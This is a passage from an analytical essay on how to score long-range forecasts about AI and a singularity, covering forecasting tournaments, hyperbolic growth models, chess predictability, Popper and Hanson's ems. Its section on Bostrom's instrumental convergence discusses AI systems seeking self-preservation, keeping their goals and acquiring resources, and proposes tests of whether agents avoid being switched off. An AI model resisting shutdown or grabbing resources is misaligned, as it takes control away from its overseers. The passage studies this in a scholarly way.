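Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If we treat each group as one forecaster, each result shifts the odds towards the experts' view by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying the four factors gives a combined factor of about 65, but only if the results are independent. They clearly aren't, because anything that speeds up progress in language models generally will raise all four scores. If all four results reflect a single surprise, the combined factor is more like two to four.

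It is also unclear how much of this should carry over to extinction. Suppose a superforecaster sees a 20% chance that AI capable of taking over the world will exist this century, and a 2% chance that it would then kill everybody. That makes 0.4%. An AI expert might say 60% and 5%, which makes 3%. Fast progress on benchmarks could persuade the superforecaster to raise the 20% to 60%, and their risk of extinction would triple to 1.2%. But a mathematics score says very little about whether the second number should be 2% or 5%, so the rest of the disagreement would survive. (The split is invented for illustration.)

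The results on climate technology give another reason for caution about the experts' success. Both groups expected too much progress, and the experts missed by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Specialists may tend to expect quick progress in their own field, which would have made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Two climate technologies are too few to establish that, but it would fit the overall result that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

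Participants in both groups easily outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes these results partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

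That explanation is convincing, and it limits what we can infer from a good score on these questions. An algorithm that extends trends contains no model of a singularity and can't predict one. If it scores as well as the best humans, a human's good score on the same questions is not evidence that the human could predict a singularity.

Tournament participants whose short-run forecasts had been accurate so far were about as worried about extinction as those who had done badly. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

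A weak relationship could still exist. Even with all 169 participants, chance alone could easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, especially when several of them depend on the same trend, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would shrink to about 0.14 and could go undetected.

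The correlation also doesn't show that skill fails to carry over to long horizons. It relates short-run accuracy to opinions about extinction, and later accuracy can't be measured because nobody knows the long-run outcomes yet. The better short-run forecasters were on both sides of the argument about extinction, so siding with them would not have resolved it.

The people in the tournament may also have been unusual. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risks is common in that movement. So the difference between the groups may partly reflect who was willing to spend months discussing these risks.

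A separate survey of the public suggests that estimates this small may not reflect stable beliefs. When researchers asked for the risk of extinction as odds ("one in...") instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect would still matter if it were a thousand times smaller. Short-run questions are of little use for studying this problem, because most of their answers lie in a range where people are used to percentages.

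In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists which research on AI forecasting should come first. One of the topics the specialists rated highest was how to validate forecasts that have only partly settled. The tournament should eventually provide a test of long-range accuracy, because the organisers plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions settling in 2024, 2030 and 2050. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. If he has, the odds will shift towards the experts' view by a factor of nine, and if he hasn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

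## Growth curves that predict a singularity

Some growth curves predict a singularity, which an algorithm that extends a steady trend can't do. If a quantity grows faster the larger it gets, the curve that best fits its past may reach infinity on a specific date. Researchers have calculated several such dates since 1960, and some are now close enough, or far enough in the past, to check.

### A doomsday in November 2026

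In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that they closely followed the curve

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. At t = 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, the denominator is zero and the population is infinite. They gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

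| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Annual growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| Early October 2026 | 1,700 billion | 8.3 billion | over 900% |

For more than thirty years the forecast seemed to be doing well. Umpleby's 1987 check was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the article and its doomsday. The curve overtook the real population at about that time.

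The growth rate showed that the forecast was failing by 1980, seven years before Umpleby's check. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, but the curve needed more than 2.1% from 1980 onwards. Population was ahead of schedule in 1987 only because it had grown faster than the curve in earlier decades. Anyone checking a forecast of accelerating growth should therefore look at the growth rate, since the total can stay on schedule long after the acceleration has stopped.

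Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population grows faster per head. Growth per head stopped rising with population when people began to have fewer children. The average fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Birth rates fell while living standards were rising, so the model's neglect of finite resources doesn't seem to be the main reason it failed, although a later commentary, *End of the world in 2026?*, blames that neglect. One explanation in the economic literature is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

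The margin of 5.5 years was also far too narrow, because it covered only the uncertainty that remains if the formula is right. According to the same commentary, a doomsday around 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also fits the data reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against their own forecast rather than an event that had happened, so the shrinking errors don't show that the predictions became more accurate.

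Von Foerster and his coauthors may not have meant their equation as a forecast. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for his argument. They claimed only that population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Growth did not continue that way, so strictly speaking the claim was never tested. To score a conditional forecast like this one, we would also need to know how likely the forecaster thought the condition was.

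### How growth reaches infinity

Suppose a quantity y grows according to

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b).

The growth rate of y, as a fraction of its size, is a·y^b. If b = 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the growth rate increases by a factor of 2^b each time y doubles, so each doubling takes 1/2^b as long as the one before.

For example, if b = 1 and the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5. The total stays below 80 years however many doublings we add, so y passes every finite size before year 80. With exponential growth, every doubling would take 40 years, and y would be finite at every date.

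The exact date comes from dividing both sides by y^(1+b) and integrating, which gives

1/y^b = 1/y₀^b − a·b·t,

where y₀ is the starting size. The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(a·b·y₀^b).

For 1/y^b to be zero, y must be infinite. On von Foerster's curve, b is about 1.01, so each doubling of y takes about half the time remaining until doomsday.

Fairly ordinary economic assumptions lead to the same behaviour. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all of them. With twice the resources used twice as efficiently, output quadruples. If reinvestment also quadruples, each input rises from 2 to 6 in the next generation and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. Standard growth models avoid this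 by assuming that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates however rich the economy becomes. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, argues that such models produce steady growth only because economists assume it from the start.

### What the infinity means

After t*, the formula requires raising a negative number to a fractional power, which in general gives no real number, so it gives no forecast for that period. It does imply that it will stop working by t* at the latest. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that singularities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This is close to Vinge's claim that our models must be discarded, but it is weaker because it applies only to a particular model, and others might still work.

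Growth curves that predict a singularity usually give impossible values before they reach infinity. About a year and a half before von Foerster's doomsday, the population would have to double in nine months, which would be practically impossible even if every woman had a baby. About eleven hours before it, there would be one person for every square metre of land.

What follows depends heavily on which neglected factor intervenes. Roodman ran a simulation in which economic activity uses up natural resources. Output took off, exhausted the resources and fell to zero. Without that feature, it went to infinity. An observer with a long record of the slow period before the take-off could hardly have known which outcome to expect. Roodman also suggests that innovations take time to spread, in which case growth could be enormous but never infinite.

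### A date that keeps moving

Roodman applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE. His model includes random shocks, so it allows for many possible histories. He estimates b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, and the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

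That last figure assumes the model is right. Anyone who thinks there is at least a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and that the correct one has no infinity should put the probability of no infinity at 1% or more.

Roodman tested the model on data it had not seen. For each date, he used only the earlier observations, simulated thousands of paths forward, and checked where the actual figure fell among them. If the model is right, the 14 results of this calibration test should spread evenly between the lowest and highest percentiles, in no particular order. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the chance of at least three consecutive results above the 90th percentile among the 14 would be only about 1%. The model underestimated growth in the industrial revolution and has overestimated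 it recently.

The date also depends on which data are used. When Roodman includes rough estimates back to a million BCE, the median moves to 2060 if he uses every year since 1950, and to 2041 if he uses only about every tenth year. The same model applied to population alone gives 2175.

One of Roodman's robustness checks gave a more worrying result. When he stopped his series in 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031. Another economist's estimates of historical output, also stopped in 2000, gave 2022. Adding the next 19 years of data to Roodman's own series moved its date from 2031 to 2047, so the predicted singularity went from 31 years away to 28. If this continues, the model will always predict a singularity within a few decades, and nobody will be able to score the forecast by waiting for the date.

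### Jumps instead of a curve

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, instead treats the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In his preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and under industry it is heading towards doubling every 6.3 years. His average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which went to infinity in 2004.

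If the next jump in the growth rate is as large as the earlier ones, the economy will then double every one to three weeks. This estimate is based on only three past jumps, and the first is a comparison with the growth of animal brains. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

Hanson also tested his model on held-back data, using figures up to 1900 to predict how much output would grow by 2000. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, and a simpler version, which adds four exponentials together, predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The simpler version fits the whole record almost as well as the preferred one, with an average error of 1.8%, but its range for the next doubling time is about 18 days to four years. The narrower estimate of one to three weeks comes from the preferred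 version, which did worse in the test.

In the preferred version, industry becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020, which gives another prediction we can now check. The formula implies growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising to 5.5% in 2020. On Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Hanson's data also allow for improvements in the quality of goods, worth roughly 0.7 points a year, but even with that added, growth was slower than the formula implies.

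In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says the future will test his main idea, since he expects the change to a much faster growth mode to take less than five years. The change would be easy to recognise once it had happened, but hard to see coming. In his example, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. A growth rate of 4% would therefore rise to about 4.2% in 2041, which no economist could distinguish from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

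Recent work on productivity finds growth that is slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared two models of total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Productivity rises by a constant percentage each year in the exponential model and by a constant amount in the additive model, which corresponds to b = −1 in the equation above. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 in the first year, after 50 years it will be 269 in the exponential model and 200 in the additive one. Across countries and periods, the data favoured the additive model even when the researchers started out assuming it was unlikely. Professional forecasts also fitted it better.

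This doesn't directly contradict Roodman, whose measure of output also includes growth in population and capital. The additive model also needs occasional jumps in the size of the yearly increments, which *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) dates to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Such a model can forecast well for decades at a time, but it would have been wrong about growth after each of those dates. Unless it explains when the jumps occur, its success since 1930 is weak evidence about whether AI will cause another.

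### Looking for symptoms

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asked what we should already be able to see if a singularity were on its way. He hoped to provide a "running scoreboard" showing whether growth was speeding up, slowing down or staying steady.

Nordhaus asks how easily information can replace everything else. Computing has become cheaper very quickly, but people still need food, and factories need materials and workers. Suppose an economy uses equal amounts of computing and labour, and computing then increases a thousandfold while labour stays the same. If the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output roughly doubles and can't rise beyond that, however much computing is added. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2), output rises about 266-fold and can keep rising without limit as computing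 grows. An elasticity above 1 in production is the condition for Nordhaus's singularity. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson's discussion of the paper, a typical simulation uses an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that improves by 10% a year. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

Nordhaus's first test concerns consumers. If demand is going to make information products dominate the economy, people should spend a growing share of their money on the things that are getting cheaper fastest. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that the share spent on such things tended to shrink. The other six tests concern production.

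| What to measure | What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income | It approaches 100% | It was rising by about 0.5 points a year |
| Price of capital goods | It falls quickly | Outside computing, it was falling slowly |
| Capital relative to output | It rises | It was falling slowly |
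| Information's share of all capital | It approaches 100% | It was rising, but would take over a century |
| Wage growth | It speeds up | It had not sped up |

By Hanson's count, four of the six have the wrong sign. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the conclusion as "not before 2100". The two shares that were moving in the right direction would get there at roughly that date if they kept up their recent pace.

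These tests are more useful than a predicted date because people can repeat them every year without waiting for the singularity. They can also provide evidence about narrower claims. Slowing productivity growth, for example, is evidence against the claim that computers were already transforming the American economy in the 2010s. The inference to 2100 is much weaker because it extends current trends in a straight line, while the hypothesis being tested is that those trends will bend. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the results would have been if a singularity were coming. In Nordhaus's own model, the symptoms build up over decades, so their absence is strong evidence against a coming singularity, but in Hanson's, all six tests could look normal until a few years before the change.

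The elasticity could also change if AI systems became able to do work that only people can do now. Information would then be a better substitute for labour, and estimates from the twentieth century would no longer apply. Most of the data predate today's AI systems and need updating before anyone uses them to judge those systems.

### Scoring the approach

A forecaster can make a growth curve easier to test by setting thresholds it should pass before it reaches infinity. Roodman's essay plots a version of his curve without random shocks, which reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. On that curve, world growth should have passed 5% a year in about 2011, and it should pass 10% in about 2029 and 30% in about 2041, six years before the curve reaches infinity. Actual growth has mostly been between 3% and 4%, so the first prediction was wrong, and the second can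 be checked fairly soon. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) calls growth of 30% a year "explosive".

A miss in 2029 would count against the curve, but much less against Davidson's explanation of growth. He thinks growth accelerated for thousands of years because more output led to more people, who had more ideas, and that the acceleration stopped when richer societies began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, more output would again mean more workers, and growth could accelerate. Someone who believes this can accept that growth will stay near 3% until such systems exist. To test their view, we would have to ask them which jobs AI will take over first and how much faster output should grow after that.

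## Predicting the actions of a more capable mind

The strong Event Horizon claim, that nobody can foresee what follows superhuman intelligence, does not depend on growth curves. The bluntest version of the argument for it is that we can predict nothing about something smarter than we are. Chess is a good test of this because weak players have faced much stronger ones for centuries and anyone can check the results.

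### Chess results and chess moves

A beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can safely forecast that the grandmaster will win. The Elo rating system puts numbers on such forecasts. Each player has a rating, which rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. According to the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*, the expected score of a player rated D points above the opponent is

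e = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A 400-point advantage gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an 800-point advantage gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, checked forecasts of this kind against 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010.

| Rating advantage | Expected score from the formula | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 180 points | 74% | about 70% |
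| 240 points | 80% | about 76% |
| 400 points | 91% | 88% |
| 700–900 points | 98–99% | about 98–100% |

Favourites did a little worse than the formula implies, and Sonas found that shrinking every gap by a sixth corrects most of the error. But the result becomes easier to predict as the gap grows, contrary to the blunt argument.

Some people extend such predictions far beyond any recorded game. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) says its authors would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, in a match nobody has held against all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. They expect AlphaZero to win 100 games before the humans win one. To be 90% sure of that, they would have to think the humans would win at most about one in 950 of the games that weren't drawn.

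Moves are harder to predict than results, but they can still be predicted better than chance. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each learned from 12 million online games between players at one level, with ratings from about 1100 to 1900. The model of 1100-rated players, who are below average for the site they played on, chose the same move as the strongest version of Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, 57% of the time. It matched Stockfish, a more traditional engine, 42% of the time. Picking at random from 30 legal moves would produce a match about 3% of the time.

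The positions came from games between ordinary players, and many probably had an obvious best move, such as recapturing a piece. A 57% match rate also wouldn't let anyone play like Leela. If the matches were independent, the chance of choosing the same move as Leela on all 40 moves of a game would be about one in six billion.

*Maia-2* (2024) reports a similar test with strong human players. The model of 1100-rated players predicted 46% of the moves of players rated above 2000, while the model of 1900-rated players predicted 53%. On another set of positions, the two models' average log scores for the strong players' moves were −1.79 and −1.58, roughly equivalent to guessing among six and five equally likely moves, respectively. The weaker model was clearly worse, but its predictions were still informative about the stronger players' moves.

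Greater skill alone doesn't make it easy to predict a less capable mind. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that no version of the chess engine Leela matched more than 46% of the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900, and no version of Stockfish matched more than 41%. Every Maia model did at least as well as the best engine because it was trained on human games. The comparison is a little unfair to the engines, which choose the best move instead of the one a person would play. Part of the difficulty of predicting another mind seems to come from how different it is, rather than how much more capable it is.

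People can also learn to predict a stronger player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to find the best move in these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. They matched AlphaZero in 0%, 25%, 33% and 38% of the positions before studying its answers, and in 42%, 42%, 58% and 44% afterwards.

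The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, so the improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody tested a comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, and the second set of positions may have been easier.

The grandmasters also had the advantage that AlphaZero's ideas overlap with theirs, which may not be true in other cases. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) detected many human chess concepts in its network, although it was not trained on human games. A mind that thought about the world in unfamiliar terms might be much harder to learn from, and before a singularity there would be no examples to study.

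### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a smarter agent's actions but confident of their outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that a weaker chess player can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, but that doesn't mean the player knows nothing.

Suppose a forecaster has no idea what Deep Blue will do and gives each of its 20 legal moves a 5% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Now suppose a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the forecaster's probabilities. The forecaster has the same beliefs about the next move in both games, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

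A perfect reasoner could work out the likely result of a game from its beliefs about every possible move, but people can't work through all the ways a game might continue. Scoring only their forecasts of moves would therefore miss the most valuable thing they know, which is who will probably win. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, the forecaster should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue has probably seen something the forecaster missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

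This kind of forecast works only if the forecaster knows the stronger mind's goal and that it is competent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns but is confident they will arrive. If he didn't know where his friend was going, knowing that his friend drives well would barely help him predict where they would end up.

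Uncertainty about a player's aim limits how confidently we can forecast a win. Suppose we are 80% sure that a chess player with an 800-point rating advantage wants to win, and think that otherwise the player will lose on purpose. The expected score is 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.79, and even an infinitely strong player couldn't raise it above 0.80. We can usually ignore this uncertainty in chess, but it may be most of the difficulty in predicting what a superhuman mind will do.

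Chess also has fixed rules. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. We couldn't assume the same of a mind that was superhuman at everything. At the other extreme, superhuman play is impossible in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, because people already know the best moves.

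To score a forecast that a superintelligence will get what it wants, someone has to write down beforehand what it wants. Otherwise, people could declare whatever happened to have been the goal. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goals from the results of its earlier actions, which is reasonable as long as the inferred goal is then used to predict something new.

### What Popper's argument rules out

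Even without superhuman minds, the philosopher Karl Popper thought that he could prove the course of history unpredictable. *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
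3. So we can't predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, if we could work out today what we will first learn in 2040, we would already know it. A physicist who derived the theory of relativity in 1890 as a forecast for 1905 would have discovered it in 1890.

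This argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but it permits many other forecasts. People can forecast whether or when somebody will solve a known problem without having the solution. A mathematician can be 95% sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without being able to prove it. Popper himself accepted predictions from economic theory about what will happen under stated conditions. The argument also applies only to a society predicting its own discoveries. A chemistry teacher can predict what the students will find in tomorrow's experiment, and a superhuman mind might be able to predict our discoveries in the same way.

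The main weakness of Popper's argument is that its conclusion is broader than its premises support. They imply only that we can't predict the parts of history that depend on what new discoveries contain. Scientists made many unforeseen discoveries between 1997 and 2022, but Tetlock and colleagues' experts still forecast nuclear proliferation well over that period, because those discoveries hardly affected the outcome. After a singularity, nearly all of history might depend on what new discoveries contain, and the argument would then be far more damaging than it is now.

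Popper also argued that watching a unique process doesn't enable us to foresee its next stage. In a passage reproduced by Farnam Street, he points out that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar won't help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. This is again the problem of the missing reference class, since a biologist who has seen other caterpillars develop can predict the butterfly, but we have seen only one technological civilisation.

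*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about a singularity between what Popper called technological prediction and what he called prophecy. A technological prediction describes what will happen if people build something in a certain way, so engineers can use it to decide what to change, unlike a prophecy, which describes what will happen whatever people do.

Popper's distinction would be easy to test on a small scale. Researchers could take a list of open problems and make sealed forecasts of which ones people will solve within five years and what the key idea in each solution will be. If Popper is right, they should be much worse at predicting the ideas than at predicting which problems get solved.

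### Physical limits

Some forecasts require no knowledge of a mind's goals or discoveries, because the laws of physics apply to it whatever it wants. If the speed of light is a real limit, nothing that leaves Earth in 2050 will reach the nearest star before 2054.

Chaos limits even a superhuman forecaster. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball, whose position becomes about five times as uncertain each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 240 million, from the size of an atom to the size of the disks. Thinking harder doesn't help, and measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

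A mind that can't predict where the ball will go might still control it, such as by putting a rail on the table. Engineers have got round limits in similar ways. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Abbe calculated that light microscopes couldn't distinguish details smaller than about half the wavelength of light, or roughly 200 nanometres. His physics was right, but researchers later got past the limit by making fluorescent molecules light up at different times. We should therefore trust a limit that follows directly from a basic law much more than one that assumes a particular method.

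Bostrom (2012) also mentions in *The Superintelligent Will* that a superintelligence might exploit undiscovered physical phenomena. We can't rule that out, though relativity and quantum mechanics barely changed Newton's predictions for the ordinary objects on which people had tested them. Forecasts based on basic physical laws are easy to score and will probably score very well. But they don't help us choose between forecasters, because nearly all forecasters accept the same laws, and they leave open almost everything people want to know about life after a singularity.

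### Bostrom's three routes

We could predict more of a mind's actions if we knew its goals. Bostrom argues that we can't simply assume that a very intelligent machine would have sensible goals. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including calculating the digits of pi forever. He nevertheless suggests three ways to predict what such a machine would try to do.

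The first is design. Bostrom argues that if programmers can give a machine a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, perhaps before they have built it. His claim is explicitly conditional on their success, and they may fail. The claim is easy to test on systems that already exist. Developers could publish how they expect a new system to behave in situations it hasn't met, run it in those situations, and score the forecasts. To test whether weaker minds can predict stronger ones, they could have an older AI system make forecasts too. Good results would not show whether a much more capable system would behave the same way.

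The second route is inheritance, in which a machine that starts as a detailed copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives. Bostrom warns that copying or later improvements could easily corrupt those motives.

The chess experiments offer a crude test of both points. The Maia models learned from players of very different strengths, but any two of them chose the same move at least 65% of the time, more often than any of them agreed with an engine. Their shared training on human play mattered more than the skill of the players they learned from. But when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead, which is how engines become strong, its accuracy at predicting people fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Choosing chess moves is very different from having motives, but Bostrom worries about this kind of drift.

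The third route is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require us to know the agent's final goal. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring more resources. For example, a machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on and has more computers.

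Bostrom allows for many exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence, and one that wants others to trust it may change its goals so that it keeps its promises. He also stresses that the thesis predicts an agent's aims, not the particular actions it will take to achieve them. John Danaher, in a post for the think tank IEET, concludes only that the thesis makes superintelligent AI "slightly more predictable".

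Some philosophers have recently questioned even that. Suppose an agent's desires are completely random, and it must choose between being switched off and staying on, which lead to different outcomes. It is equally likely to prefer either outcome, so we have no reason to expect it to protect itself. On this view, most items on Bostrom's list are no more likely than not to attract an agent with random desires.

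The usual reply is that staying on normally gives an agent more choices later. If it can then choose among n outcomes, and being switched off leads to only one, the chance that its favourite requires staying on is n/(n + 1). With nine outcomes, that is 90%. But this works only if the agent controls which outcome it gets. If staying on led to one of the nine at random, the chance that the agent would prefer to stay on could be 50% again, depending on how its desires are distributed.

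The disagreement is largely about whether real situations resemble the first case or the second. A superintelligence would presumably have a lot of control, which supports Bostrom's view. Critics also point out that a step can help with a goal without being the best step available. For example, grabbing resources might provoke people into switching the machine off. Real AI systems are also trained for particular purposes rather than given random goals, which could make self-preservation more or less common than the formula suggests.

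The forecast "AI will seek power" is too vague to score unless it is made specific, as in "the agent will avoid being switched off in at least 80% of these trials." Experimenters could ask both sides for forecasts, then give many agents different goals in a simulated world and vary how many choices an agent gains by staying on. The n/(n + 1) formula would provide specific numbers to test.

### Deriving a society from one technology

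Even if we knew what one mind wanted, we might not know what would happen when many such minds competed. Economists often predict the result of competition without predicting any individual's decisions, and some have tried to do the same for advanced machines.

Thorstad relies on economists' finding that good research ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad thinks that machines trying to improve themselves would face the same problem.

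This prediction is useful because people can measure research productivity every year. But productivity fell eighteen-fold over 43 years, or by half about once a decade, so researchers could maintain the pace of progress by doubling their effort every ten years. If AI systems did the research, the number of researchers might double much faster, and a singularity could then happen even if productivity kept falling at the same rate.

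Robin Hanson makes a far more detailed attempt in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes one new technology, the ability to scan a human brain and run a working copy (an "em") on a computer, and uses standard economics and other established theories to work out what society would be like.

Suppose an em, a computer emulation of a human brain, can earn $20 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Making another copy is profitable, so people keep making copies until competition pushes wages down to almost $1. Hanson concludes that ems would become extremely numerous and earn barely enough to live on. Most would be copies of a small number of unusually productive people, many would think far faster than humans, and the economy might double about once a month. Ordinary humans would live off their investments.

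Many of these conclusions depend on several assumptions at once, any of which could fail. Governments might restrict copying, or companies might edit ems until they no longer thought like people. If a forecast needs ten independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being right, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are right. The starting condition may also never hold, because AI companies have made their recent progress by training neural networks, not by copying brains. In that case nobody will be able to score the book's forecasts.

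The argument about wages is more robust than the rest because it assumes only that workers are cheap to copy and that their owners compete. It would apply to any AI system that could do people's jobs, whether or not it had a human mind. Hanson's conclusions about how ems would live and feel depend on ems remaining human in most respects.

Researchers could test the method on the past by describing a little-known historical society to economists, with the names and places removed, and telling them about one technology that arrived there. The economists would forecast what wages, population and the size of towns would be fifty years after its arrival. The researchers would then compare these forecasts with the records and with guesses by people with no training in economics. Success would be good evidence that economic theory can predict the effects of a new technology, but the test couldn't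 show whether the theory also works for new kinds of mind.

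## Scoring forecasts before or without an outcome

Scores based on outcomes come too late to help anyone choose between forecasts about 2100, and for some questions they never come. Researchers have therefore compared forecasts with other things, such as other people's forecasts, the forecaster's own answers to related questions, and events that happen sooner.

### Predicting other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organisers can calculate the scores on the day the forecasts come in and use the combined median as the answer to the question. A forecaster who expects the other team to look hard for the truth can best predict that team's median by looking for the truth too.

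*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) first tested the idea on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, about 1,300 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID cases in India. The researchers offered one group $100 prizes for the five most accurate forecasters. They offered a second group the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and told a third group that a lottery would decide the winners.

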